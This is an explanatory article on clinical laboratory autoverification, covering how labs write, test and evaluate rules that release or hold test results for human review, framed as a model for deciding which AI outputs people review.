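# Choosing which AI outputs people review, on the model of clinical laboratory autoverification

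## How laboratories and AI deployers came to share a review problem

In autoverification, which some sources call autovalidation, software releases a medical test result without human review if the result passes a fixed set of rules. Hospital laboratories adopted it because their instruments produce results much faster than trained staff can read them. The rules usually run in middleware, software that sits between the instruments and the laboratory's record system. A result that fails a rule waits for a person to review it. AI deployers, the organisations that use AI systems and answer for their outputs, now have to make a similar choice about which outputs a person reviews.

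### One blood sample

Suppose a doctor orders a potassium test for a ward patient. A nurse finds the patient, draws blood into a tube, labels it and sends it to the laboratory. Laboratory staff register the tube and spin it in a centrifuge, and an instrument measures the potassium. The result goes to the patient's record, where the doctor has to read it and act on it. Laboratories sort errors by whether they arise before, during or after the measurement.

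Before the measurement, a nurse may draw blood from the wrong patient or mislabel the tube. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious accident. Some tubes contain a potassium salt that stops blood from clotting. If a little of it gets into another tube, the instrument correctly measures what is in that tube, but the potassium result is too high for the patient and the calcium result too low.

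Technologists check that an instrument still measures correctly by running quality control samples, whose values are already known. Errors still occur. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* (Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the university hospital in Utrecht. A baby's lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, came back as 858, compared with 51 the day before. Doctors suspected pancreatitis and started giving extra fluids. When the laboratory repeated the analysis, it got 28.

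After the measurement, staff may report the wrong number, or nobody may read the right one.

For a long time, technologists and pathologists read every result before it was reported. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit body that writes laboratory standards, described the rules they applied as "mental algorithms" in *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006). At a Turkish hospital laboratory that handles about 270,000 tests a month, reviewers considered the patient's age and diagnosis, the times at which the sample was taken and received, warnings from the instrument, and the previous result, according to Çinpolat (2026) in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*. Çinpolat calls the process subjective and heavily reliant on experience. Reviewers also don't see the patient, so they can detect a mix-up of patients only if the result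 looks odd for the person named on the tube.

Mrazek and colleagues report in their review that 62% to 68% of laboratory errors arise before measurement, 13% to 15% during it and 19% to 23% after. These figures come from two surveys at an Italian hospital. In the later one, doctors and nurses on the wards reported 393 questionable findings among 51,746 analyses, and the laboratory confirmed 160 as errors. Westgard pointed out in *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007) that this method would miss any error that produced a believable number. The survey's error rate of about 0.3% is therefore better read as a minimum.

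### Many outputs, few errors, few reviewers

Laboratories and AI deployers face the same general problem. Their systems produce many outputs, a small share of which are wrong. Nobody knows in advance which ones, and the people who could tell have time to check only some of them properly.

In *Factors associated with analytical errors in blood chemistry tests*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 18,015,323 tests from Korea. Staff had rerun 58,637 of these, or about 0.3%, because an alert pointed to a large change from the patient's last result or to a dangerously abnormal value. The reruns found measurement errors in 1.66% of those cases, or roughly 970 of the 18 million tests. The real total is presumably higher, but the reruns do not show by how much, because they did not cover the other 17.96 million tests.

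People who review every result can tire and miss errors. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory receives some 8,000 specimens a day and delivers about one result per second around the clock. Its co-director Darci Block said, in a talk that Titus (2022) reported for the trade magazine CAP Today, that checking by hand at this pace had tired the staff and become a possible source of errors. Oosterhuis (2000), in *Evaluation of LabRespond, a new automated validation system*, planted 163 false values among 5,421 test results and gave them all to nine clinical chemists. The best of them caught 71.2% of the false values and the worst 23.9%.

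Laboratories use routing rules, which decide what happens to each output. A rule can release the output, hold it until a person has reviewed it, or block it so that it does not go out at all. Block's laboratory sometimes applies two of these treatments to a single sample. When red blood cells burst in the tube, they spill potassium, and an instrument can measure how much bursting has occurred. If it exceeds a limit, the middleware blocks the potassium result and the laboratory asks for a new sample, while the other results from the same tube go out as usual. Holding the potassium result for review would achieve little, because no reviewer can work out the patient's true potassium from a spoiled sample. Block's general policy is to hold a result only where a technologist can add something, for instance by looking for a clot or repeating the test with a different volume.

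### Counting hits and misses

The counts in this table are invented. A system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a routing rule holds 1,070 for review.

| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 990 (false alarms) | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

A miss is a wrong output that goes out without anyone catching it, and a false alarm is a correct output that the rule holds. The other measures follow from the cells:

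- Pass rate, the share of all outputs released without human review: 8,930 / 10,000 = 89.3%.
- Sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that the check catches: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity, the share of correct outputs that it lets through: 8,910 / 9,900 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of held outputs that turn out to be wrong: 80 / 1,070 = 7.5%.

The rule passes nine in ten correct outputs, yet only about one in thirteen of the outputs it holds for review is actually wrong. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than real errors. The share of held outputs that are wrong falls further as the system makes fewer errors. If only 10 outputs in 10,000 were wrong and the rule kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 8 errors and raise 999 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of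 0.8%.

A deployer can't judge a rule's safety from its pass rate alone, because the pass rate only measures how much review work the rule saves. A rule that releases every output has a pass rate of 100% but misses every error.

Real figures exist for VALAB, a commercial program that applies several thousand hand-written rules to laboratory reports. *Evaluation of the VALAB expert system* (2009) compared its decisions on 591 blood count reports with the consensus of seven experts. VALAB released 334 reports, a pass rate of 56.5%. The experts thought that 82 of the 591 needed further work, and VALAB had released 24 of those. It had also held 199 reports that the experts considered fine. Sensitivity was therefore 70.7%, specificity 60.9% and positive predictive value 22.6%. The positive predictive value is three times that of the invented rule, despite far worse specificity, because 14% of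 these reports needed attention rather than 1%. Comparing positive predictive values between two sites makes little sense unless their error rates are similar.

All these measures also depend on who decides what counts as wrong. Oosterhuis's experiment had 163 planted errors, but three or more of the chemists rejected 281 results. Some of the unaltered values evidently looked suspicious to several chemists. Whether holding those values is a false alarm or good judgement depends on whether the standard is the planted errors or the chemists' agreement.

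The rate of automatic release also depends on whether a laboratory counts tests or tubes. Çinpolat's laboratory automatically released 71% of its individual test results but only 21% when counted by tube. A gap of that size is expected if a tube passes only when every test on it passes. If a tube has five tests, each with an independent 71% chance of passing, the whole tube passes about 18% of the time. A laboratory could truthfully report either figure, but the tube figure better reflects how often a specialist still has to open a patient's results.

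### Likely to be wrong, or important?

Everything so far concerns whether an output is likely to be wrong. Routing rules often mix this question with whether it would matter if the output were wrong, or if it were right and nobody noticed.

A case from 1969 shows most clearly the difference between a wrong result and an urgent one. *The Origin and Evolution of Critical Laboratory Values* (Lundberg, 2023) describes a young man who arrived at the Los Angeles County hospital in a coma, with a cut on his scalp, and was sent to the neurosurgical ward. His blood glucose was 6 mg per 100 ml, which is low enough to destroy the brain. The laboratory measured it correctly and returned the paper result to the ward within two hours of receiving the sample, but the doctors were busy with other very sick patients and did not see it. An intern noticed the number the next morning and gave glucose at once,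 too late to save the patient. Because the result was correct, even a perfect error detector would have released it without comment.

Laboratories call such a result a critical value, meaning it is so abnormal that a clinician must be told at once, whether or not the laboratory doubts it. A delta check looks for possible errors. It holds a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one, as the Utrecht baby's lipase did, because a large jump may mean a faulty measurement or another patient's blood.

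How often a type of error occurs is likewise a poor guide to how much harm it does. Van Moll and colleagues classified 327 incident reports from Utrecht. Errors before measurement made up 77%, but only 10 of those 252 (4%) had major or disastrous consequences for the patient, compared with 8 of 44 errors during measurement and 7 of 26 after it. These are small numbers from voluntary reports, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Van Moll and colleagues plausibly suggest that an early error often just stops or delays the test, while a late one is harder to detect and can lead to the wrong treatment. Westgard noted a similar pattern in the Italian survey, where measurement errors were the least common type but accounted for 24 of the 46 errors that led to inappropriate care.

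In practice, both kinds of rule tend to send results to the same queue. In Çinpolat's laboratory, a result with a critical value or a failed delta check goes to a specialist, along with the name of the rule that stopped it. The name is useful because a critical value needs a telephone call, while a failed delta check needs an investigation. The two rules also need to be judged differently. More than 98% of the reruns that Kim and colleagues studied turned up no error, which is a fair reason to ask whether so many reruns are necessary. It is not a reason to stop telling doctors about critical values, since those are worth reporting precisely when they are correct.

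### Where the rules came from

The Los Angeles death led Lundberg's department to draw up a short list of results that staff had to telephone to the ward. Lundberg published it in Medical Laboratory Observer (MLO) in 1972, and laboratories across the United States had their own versions within weeks. In MLO's *Critical lab values* (2024), Lundberg defined a critical value as a result that indicates a danger to life unless someone acts quickly, and for which an appropriate action exists. Delta checks, which compare a patient's result with an earlier one, developed over the same years. *Use of Delta Checks* (Yenice, 2017) traces the idea to Lindberg in 1967 and credits Nosanchuk and Gottmann with using it by hand in 1974 to find specimens from the wrong patient. Ladenson (1975), in *Patients as their own controls*, computerized the comparison for a 1,200-bed hospital and found errors, including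 specimen mix-ups, that the other quality controls of the day did not detect.

Programs that combined many such checks followed. VALAB went into service in a hospital laboratory in November 1988. In *The Performance of the Knowledge-Based System VALAB Revisited*, Valdiguie (1996) explains that the staff were "inundated by the tedious work of validation". *VALAB*, an early report on the program, presents it as an artificial intelligence project. In a test on 200 abnormal chemistry profiles, only one of seven experts detected more of the cases that needed attention than VALAB did, but all seven raised fewer false alarms. LabRespond, the program that Oosterhuis tested in 2000, replaced hand-written rules with statistics on how plausible a value was. It caught 77.9% of the planted errors and VALAB caught 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both did at least as well as the best of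 the nine chemists, but they left many results for people to review. The reported false-positive rates of 83% and 84% appear to mean that about five in six of the rejected results had not been altered.

CLSI turned this experience into guidelines. AUTO10 (2006) gave laboratories a framework for writing and testing rules suited to their own patients. AUTO15, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019), added advice for individual fields such as chemistry and blood counts, but does not cover transfusion medicine, microbiology or the examination of tissue. CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in June 2025. Adoption of autoverification had been slower than the workload would suggest. When CLSI announced AUTO15, the committee's chair, William Marquardt, complained that most laboratories either did not use autoverification or stopped at pass rates below 60%, and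 said that more than 90% was worth aiming for.

AI deployers came to face the same choice much faster than laboratories did. Models now write code, evaluate posts and draft medical record entries in volumes too large for any staff to read closely, and people who must approve every step may stop reading what they approve. A deployer therefore has to decide which outputs to release automatically, which to hold for human review and which to block.

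## A chemistry laboratory's rules, from instrument to report

A chemistry laboratory decides which results people review by using a written list of rules, which software applies to each result as it leaves the instrument. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, describe a basic set that any laboratory can start from. They suggest beginning with common, highly automated tests, such as routine chemistry and blood counts. All the rules carry equal weight, and the software releases a result only if it passes all of them.

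### What the rules check

The list begins with the patient's data. If the record lacks the patient's age or sex, the system holds the result, because the normal range for many tests depends on them. A laboratory can also exclude a whole group, such as newborns, and have people review all of their results.

The next rules cover warnings from the instrument. An analyser attaches a warning to a result when it detects a clot, a short sample, an expired reagent or a fault of its own. Some warnings don't affect the result, so the laboratory has to decide for each warning code whether it stops release.

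The interference indices are estimates of haemolysis (burst red cells), icterus (the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice) and lipaemia (fat), each of which can distort a chemical measurement. The analyser calculates them from how the sample absorbs light. The laboratory sets separate limits for each test because haemolysis that ruins a potassium result may leave a sodium result intact. Rimac and colleagues strongly recommend measuring these indices before introducing autoverification. Otherwise staff have to find spoiled samples themselves before the software releases any results from them.

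Each test has an acceptance range, the span of values within which the software may release a result. Results outside that range go to a person, as do critical values and results that fail a delta check.

Consistency checks compare related tests from the same patient. Some use simple arithmetic. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, for example, so it can't be the larger of the two. Other checks detect specific sample-handling errors. Çinpolat's laboratory holds a potassium above 7 mmol/L if calcium, magnesium or the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is also low, the pattern seen when potassium salt from another tube contaminates the sample. A potassium above 6 with very low glucose and little haemolysis suggests that the blood stood too long before centrifuging, because living cells keep using glucose and leaking potassium. Most rules detect only that something is odd, while these also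 point to a likely cause, although Rimac and colleagues warn that disease and treatment can also upset the expected relationships.

The last rule concerns the instrument's quality control status. If a quality control sample gives an unacceptable value, the software stops releasing results. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Turkish university laboratory where the software also stops releasing results if no quality control result has arrived within 24 hours.

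### Choosing the acceptance range

The acceptance range usually holds back more results for review than any other rule, and laboratories disagree about how to set it. One option is the reference interval, which covers the middle 95% of healthy people. Some laboratories widen it by the largest measurement error they tolerate. Others use percentiles of their own past results, such as the 5th and 95th, or a clinical cutoff, such as the glucose of 11 mmol/L that doctors use in diagnosing diabetes. Laboratories can also borrow published limits, use the critical limits or the instrument's measuring range, or ask staff to agree on a figure. Rimac and colleagues favour limits that most of the reviewing staff already apply, partly because staff will then accept the system.

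The reference interval is strict because, by definition, one healthy person in twenty has a result outside it on any one test. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Ünlü Gül and colleagues tried three kinds of range on about two million past results. The pass rate was 77% with the reference interval, 83% with the interval widened for measurement error, and 85% with the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The effect varied greatly between tests. Switching from the reference interval to percentiles raised the pass rate from 42% to 93% for LDL cholesterol, but only from 64% to 68% for potassium, presumably because most of the potassium results that didn't pass were held by other rules, such as the haemolysis limit.

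Percentile limits fix in advance what share of results the rule will hold. Limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles hold about 4% of results, whether the laboratory makes many errors or none. Their width also depends on how sick the patients are. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the middle 99% of results for TSH, the hormone that drives the thyroid, ran from 0.151 to 8.456, while the reference interval was 0.380 to 4.340. Software with the wider limits can release a TSH nearly twice the healthy maximum, which is reasonable because a sick patient's result can be accurate.

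### One specimen through the rules

Suppose a clinic sends a tube from a 58-year-old woman who had the same six tests five weeks ago. The delta limits in this table come from Çinpolat's laboratory, but the patient and the other figures are fictional.

| Test | Result | Acceptance range | Previous result | Change (delta limit) | Haemolysis limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium, mmol/L | 140 | 136–145 | 138 | 1.4% (5.0%) | 1,000 | Release |
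| Potassium, mmol/L | 4.4 | 3.5–5.1 | 4.1 | 7.3% (14.4%) | 100 | Hold |
| Urea, mmol/L | 5.6 | 2.5–7.8 | 5.0 | 12.0% (34.6%) | 1,000 | Release |
| Creatinine, µmol/L | 74 | 45–90 | 70 | 5.7% (17.9%) | 1,000 | Release |
| Albumin, g/L | 42 | 35–50 | 43 | 2.3% (13.2%) | 1,000 | Release |
| Total protein, g/L | 71 | 60–80 | 72 | 1.4% (9.9%) | 500 | Release |

Her age and sex are on record, and the instrument has sent no warnings. The haemolysis index is 400, which is above the limit for potassium but below the limits for the other tests. All six values are within their acceptance ranges, none is critical, and none has changed by more than its delta limit. The ratio of albumin to total protein is 0.59, within the permitted range of 0.25 to 1. The latest quality control samples gave acceptable values. The software releases five results and holds the potassium, listing the haemolysis rule as the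 reason.

Nobody reading the numbers alone would question a potassium of 4.4, but the burst cells may have raised it from a low level into the normal range. If so, a doctor who trusted the result would leave the low potassium untreated. Because the hold ends in a request for a new blood sample, the Mayo Clinic's laboratory blocks such results outright.

Some laboratories release whole reports rather than single results. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, describe such a system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Its software waits until every result on a report is ready and then releases all of them or none, so this woman's doctor would get nothing until a person had dealt with the potassium. The original version, from 2012, covered 60 tests with 359 rules:

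- 120 for the instruments' measuring ranges
- 107 for instrument warnings
- 60 acceptance ranges
- 60 delta checks
- 8 critical limits
- 4 logical checks between tests

With so many rules and no exceptions, correct reports often fail one. In Çinpolat's example, C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, may stay high for days in an intensive care patient, and the software holds every repeat even though nothing has changed. Zhongshan's revised system avoids some of these holds by using the delta check instead of the acceptance range when the patient has a previous result. It skips the delta check too when both results fall within the reference interval.

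### Testing the rules before launch

Rimac and colleagues divide the launch test into two phases. In the first, staff enter simulated cases with values below, at and above each test's limits. If the upper limit for potassium is 5.1, they might enter 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 and check that the software releases only the first two. They also enter absurd ages, missing results, instrument errors and cases that break several rules at once. Throughout, they make sure the software can't release any real patient's result.

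Rules often fail for reasons unrelated to medicine. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, checked 833 rules for 30 tests at KingMed, a Chinese chain of medical laboratories, and deleted 51 that did not run properly. Human error accounted for 63% of the failures. In one example, someone had typed a letter in the wrong case, so the rule never produced a warning. In daily use, such a rule is hard to tell from a working rule that has nothing to flag.

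In the second phase, people and software check the same real results. The team then examines any result that the software would have released and a person would have stopped, and changes the rules where necessary. At KingMed, 6 of the 30 tests needed new rules or different settings at this stage. For example, the acceptance range for urea was too wide, and cortisol, which rises and falls through the day, had no rule about the time of the blood draw.

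KingMed's software also makes automatic release depend on this comparison. For each test, it counts the reports that passed the rules and that a reviewer then issued unchanged. Automatic release starts only when the count exceeds a target, such as 3,000. If a reviewer corrects a result that had passed, and blames a faulty or missing rule, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops. But reviewers see the software's green mark before they decide, so the count may partly measure their willingness to agree with the software.

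Real results can also expose a problem that nobody thought to simulate. Çinpolat's laboratory compared the software's decisions with daily work for about six months, over some 1.3 million results. It had widened the acceptance ranges for sodium, potassium and chloride to allow for measurement error. Staff then noticed that unstable voltage and changes in the water supply were shifting some results slightly. The shifts were too small for the delta check to catch, and the software kept releasing the affected results. The laboratory went back to the narrower reference intervals.

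Jin and colleagues cite a Chinese national standard that requires these tests to cover at least three months or 50,000 reports before launch, then at least ten working days or 5,000 reports every year. Rimac and colleagues likewise recommend a recheck at least once a year and whenever the laboratory changes a rule or part of the measuring process. Before launch, the laboratory manager approves the documented test and the staff train on the rules. In some laboratories, a person presses a button to start each round of release. Where the software instead releases each result as soon as the analysis ends, Rimac and colleagues call for a way to stop it at any moment.

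### Pass rates and turnaround times

Most published evaluations report the pass rate and the turnaround time, which is roughly how long the laboratory takes to issue a result. Çinpolat compared a month before autoverification with a month after it. The median turnaround time fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%. Staffing, instruments and test volume were about the same in both months, so the software is a plausible cause of the improvement.

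Gao and colleagues report a larger gain for thyroid tests. They used 1,391,701 results, most of them to design the rules. The pass rate was 75.2% over the first three months and 77.8% after they loosened some acceptance ranges. Median turnaround fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. The 122.1 minutes probably dates from before the laboratory introduced autoverification, because an extra 2.6 percentage points of automatic release could hardly have shortened the median by half an hour.

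The same hospital also tested rules for HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran four sets of rules on 47,887 samples. Pass rates ranged from about 79% to 84%, and each set saved roughly two hours of waiting for review. The researchers preferred the set with the highest pass rate, partly because the stricter sets held a result for review whenever HbA1c and fasting glucose fell on opposite sides of the cutoffs for diabetes. This happened in 13.2% of patients, but an average over months can easily disagree with a single morning's glucose without any error. The study did not measure how many wrong results each set released, so it can't show that the preferred set was as safe as the others.

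### What the software lets through

Zhu and colleagues measured misses by having an expert panel judge 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals and running the old and new Zhongshan rules on all of them. The old rules used limits that experienced staff had chosen. The new rules set limits at percentiles of past results and added checks. The panel would have stopped 1,808 of the reports.

| | Original 359 rules | Revised 428 rules |
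|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Reports held | 10,602 | 5,485 |
| False alarms | 8,997 | 4,119 |
| Misses | 203 | 442 |
| Sensitivity | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| Specificity | 53.1% | 78.5% |

The revised rules halved the review work but more than doubled the misses. Reviewers had 5,117 fewer reports to open, but the panel would have stopped 239 of those, about one in 21. Most of the change came from the percentile limits, since using the new limits alone in the old framework raised misses to 412. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless call the two systems comparable in effectiveness, citing overall agreement with the panel, which rose from 56.2% to 78.3%. But the panel found more than nine in ten reports acceptable, so agreement mostly measures how many good reports the software releases. Whether the reduction in review justified the extra misses depends on what was wrong with the 239 reports,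 which agreement rates don't measure.

A Croatian evaluation, *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* by Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, found far fewer misses. Of its 246,579 results, 80.66% passed. Experts objected to only 45 of the released results and thought that 2,057 of the held ones could have been released. (The paper calls these needless holds "false negatives", a term Zhu and colleagues use for misses.) Even if the 45 results were all on separate reports, they would affect 0.2% of reports, compared with 2.1% in the Zhongshan study.

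The Croatian rules may be better, or the experts may be more lenient. Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave seven reviewers the same 255 reports that the team's software had released. One reviewer would have stopped 6 of them and another 45, so the choice of reviewer can matter a lot.

Miler and colleagues also scored the risk to patients, using a method that usually multiplies ratings for a failure's severity, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it. All 45 misses scored zero. A single zero rating makes the whole product zero, so these scores only weakly support their conclusion that autoverification posed no significant risk.

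Small samples are another problem. In the thyroid study's five-day trial, the software released 4,540 specimens, and senior technologists found no misses in a random sample of 151. When a random sample of *n* contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540 specimens. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the technologists would have had to review about 3,000 released specimens without finding a miss.

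The trial's check on false alarms may also be unreliable. The technologists sampled one in ten of the held specimens and found no false alarms. Yet in a later sample of 381 held specimens, 36 had been held only because of acceptance ranges that the team then judged too strict. At that rate, the trial's sample of about 137 should have contained about a dozen false alarms. The technologists probably counted a hold as correct whenever a rule had worked as written.

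Jin and colleagues report that KingMed has released more than 3.5 million reports automatically since 2019 "without a single clinical complaint". But complaints, like the ward reports in the Italian survey, depend on someone noticing that a result looks wrong. The doctor must then suspect the laboratory rather than the patient's illness. If the error rate were a hundredth of the roughly 0.3% found in that survey, 3.5 million reports would still contain about a hundred errors. The absence of complaints makes a large, obvious failure unlikely, but it is only weak evidence of accuracy.

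### Rules learned from data

Some laboratories now train a model on past decisions instead of writing each rule by hand. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews one such system, which Zhu, Feng and colleagues (a different group from the one at Zhongshan) built in 2025 from 6,382 chemistry reports. In a double-blind test, the system had a pass rate of 88.14% and a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and median turnaround fell from 89 to 68 minutes.

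Whether that 0.62% is a good result depends on its denominator. If 100 of 10,000 reports are wrong and the system misses 0.62% of those 100, it releases fewer than one wrong report. If 0.62% of all released reports are wrong, it releases about 55, more than half of the errors. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad sensibly ask researchers to report false releases and false holds separately, along with the amount of manual review that remains.

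Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, compared learned models with a Thai hospital's existing rules on 12,641 blood counts. The existing rules had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 46%. A learned model gives each report a score, so the laboratory can choose the sensitivity it wants and see how many false alarms follow. The best model had a specificity of 81% with sensitivity set at 95%, and 69% with sensitivity set at 97.5%. In most cases, a manual count of the white cells determined whether a result was wrong, which is a firmer standard than expert opinion.

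However, the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. The standard covered white cells and platelets but not red cells, while the hospital's rules also require a haematocrit (the share of blood that consists of red cells) of at least 36%. Among the blood counts that needed no review, the average haematocrit was 37% with a standard deviation of 5.9. If those values follow a bell curve, about 43% of them fall below the limit. That rule could therefore account for most of the false alarms, and the hospital might gain a good deal just by changing it. The model also did not use delta checks, and the study did not test whether the model's performance would last.

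Retraining brings a further difficulty. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a clinical AI system whose output had influenced the staff's classifications. Those classifications later became training data for the next version and affected how well that version appeared to perform. They suggest testing each new version on an independent set of results that people have reviewed.

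## Iowa's blood count laboratory: finding which reviews were worth doing

A laboratory can also improve its hand-written rules one at a time, by finding which ones send samples to a person for no benefit. *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification* (Starks, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Iowa's 800-bed hospital did this for blood counts. The laboratory had built up its rules over a decade, and staff reported that some led to reviews with no clear clinical benefit.

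A blood count often has two parts. The count gives the numbers of red cells, white cells and platelets (cell fragments that help blood to clot), and the differential divides the white cells into types. Depending on the warning flag, the software holds only the differential or both parts. For a held differential, a technologist examines the blood on a slide. This usually takes 5 to 15 minutes, but the result takes about 90 minutes to come out. If a critical value is the only concern, Iowa's software releases the result and staff telephone the ward, so these urgent results don't add to the review queue.

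Over six months the laboratory ran 132,432 samples. About 80% had no flag and 9.7% had exactly one. The researchers paid most attention to samples with one flag, because a single rule had sent each of them to review. A sample with three flags would still be reviewed if one flag were dropped.

### The immature granulocyte flag

Immature granulocytes are young white cells that normally stay in the bone marrow but can appear in the blood during an infection or in some blood cancers. The instrument estimates their share of the white cells, and the Iowa laboratory held the differential for review when that share was 2% or more. It had chosen 2% after a validation study on an older generation of instrument. The manufacturer recommended 5%, and published limits ranged from 3% to 5%.

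This was the only flag on 3,200 samples in six months, more than seven times as many as any other flag. (The paper's abstract puts this at 6.0% of all samples, but 3,200 is 6.0% of the flags and 2.4% of the samples.)

In one 30-day period, the flag alone sent 804 samples to a technologist, and 570 of these were below 5%. The researchers checked the patients' charts for all 570. Technologists had found promyelocytes, an early form of granulocyte, in samples from 27 patients, and blasts, the even earlier cells typical of acute leukaemia, in one. All of these patients were already under follow-up for blood problems, and 14 of the 27 had a known cancer. Earlier tests had already shown all the promyelocytes and blasts that the reviews found.

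The laboratory therefore raised the limit for immature granulocytes to 5%. It left the other flags unchanged, so a sample with 3% immature granulocytes and a warning of possible blasts still goes to a technologist.

The conclusion depends on what counts as a useful review. The technologists' percentage was lower than the instrument's in 91.1% of the 570 samples and higher in 8.6%, so nearly every review changed a number. But no doctor learned of a new abnormality from these reviews. The Thai hospital that Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol studied has a stricter limit of 1.5%, and they counted any immature granulocytes in the report as a reason for review. By that standard, many of Iowa's 570 reviews would have been justified.

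Iowa's second change was to count platelets with a fluorescent dye in every sample. Its instrument can count them electrically or with the dye. The dye better distinguishes platelets from fragments of red cells, but its reagents cost about 50% more. The laboratory had previously counted electrically first and repeated the count with the dye in certain cases, mainly when the first count was below 70,000 per cubic millimetre. These repeats delayed the entire blood count.

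After both changes, the pass rate rose from 87.8% to 93.5% for blood count panels and from 85.8% to 89.8% for parts of the count that doctors ordered individually. Starks and colleagues estimate that this avoids 14,514 manual reviews a year. At ten minutes each, that comes to about 2,400 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job. The paper prints 100 hours, which doesn't fit its own figure of nearly 300 eight-hour shifts. The real saving may be smaller, because repeating a platelet count on the instrument probably takes less of a technologist's time than reading a slide.

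### What 570 reviews can rule out

Further reviews might still find something new, even though 570 found nothing. The upper limit of about 3/*n* from the thyroid trial applies here too. If a fraction *p* of such samples would reveal something new, the chance that *n* independent samples all reveal nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it when *n* is above 30.

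For Iowa, 3/570 is about 0.5%. Starks and colleagues estimate that 6,840 samples a year fall between 2% and 5% with no other flag, so the new limit could release up to 36 new findings a year without review. (Their six-month count suggests a lower volume, nearer 4,500 samples, which would make it 24.)

Even this upper limit is too low, because the formula assumes independent samples. Of the 27 patients with promyelocytes, 17 were having blood counts every day. Ten samples from one patient with known leukaemia are hardly more informative than one, and none of them is likely to reveal a new disease. The paper does not report how many patients supplied the 570 samples. If there were 200, the upper limit would be 3/200 (1.5%) of patients, and each patient whose disease went unnoticed could account for several released samples. The limit is weaker still for patients with no earlier blood tests,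 who are the most likely to have an undiscovered disease.

The laboratory may still have been right to change the rule. The figure of 36 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Even if it were 36, technologists would have to read 190 slides, or about 32 hours of work, for each new finding. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the findings are and what else the technologists could do with the time. Starks and colleagues say they know of no clinical problems since the change, but that is weak evidence for the same reason that KingMed's lack of complaints is.

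A laboratory can also make the limit depend on the patient's previous result. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) describes such a rule at Vancouver General Hospital. A patient with no previous result gets a slide review if immature granulocytes exceed 5%. If the previous result was below 5%, the limit is 10%, and if it was below 10%, the limit is 20%. This concentrates review on patients whose abnormality may be new or has become markedly worse. Vancouver's pass rate was 97.2% for blood counts alone and 88.3% for counts with a differential, although many other rules contributed to those figures.

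### Recording what each review changed

To repeat Iowa's analysis, a laboratory needs to know which rules held each sample, what the reviewer changed and whether the change mattered. Iowa had no convenient record of this. Every month, staff had to run a separate program to copy the middleware's data before it went to an off-site archive. The instrument's warnings ran together in varying combinations, and separating them by hand took so long that the researchers limited part of the analysis to 30 days. The laboratory's main record system did not receive the flags or the identity of whoever released a result. Starks and colleagues suggest a database with separate fields for both, but they had not built one, partly for lack of resources.

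Vanderbilt University Medical Center had a simpler source. When a technologist there passes a slide on to a pathologist, a form records the reason and whether the pathologist agreed with the technologist's reading. Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, went through 1,782 of these forms from about 18 months. Pathologists had changed or added something in 11% of cases, and in 6% the change was likely to affect the patient's care. The yield varied greatly with the reason for the review:

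| Reason for review | Reviews | Reading changed | Change likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low platelet count | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| High platelet count | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Low white cell count | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| High white cell count | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Atypical lymphocytes | 332 | 16 | 5 |
| Blasts | 443 | 49 | 30 |
| Large abnormal cells | 59 | 28 | 12 |
| Other | 263 | 84 | 51 |

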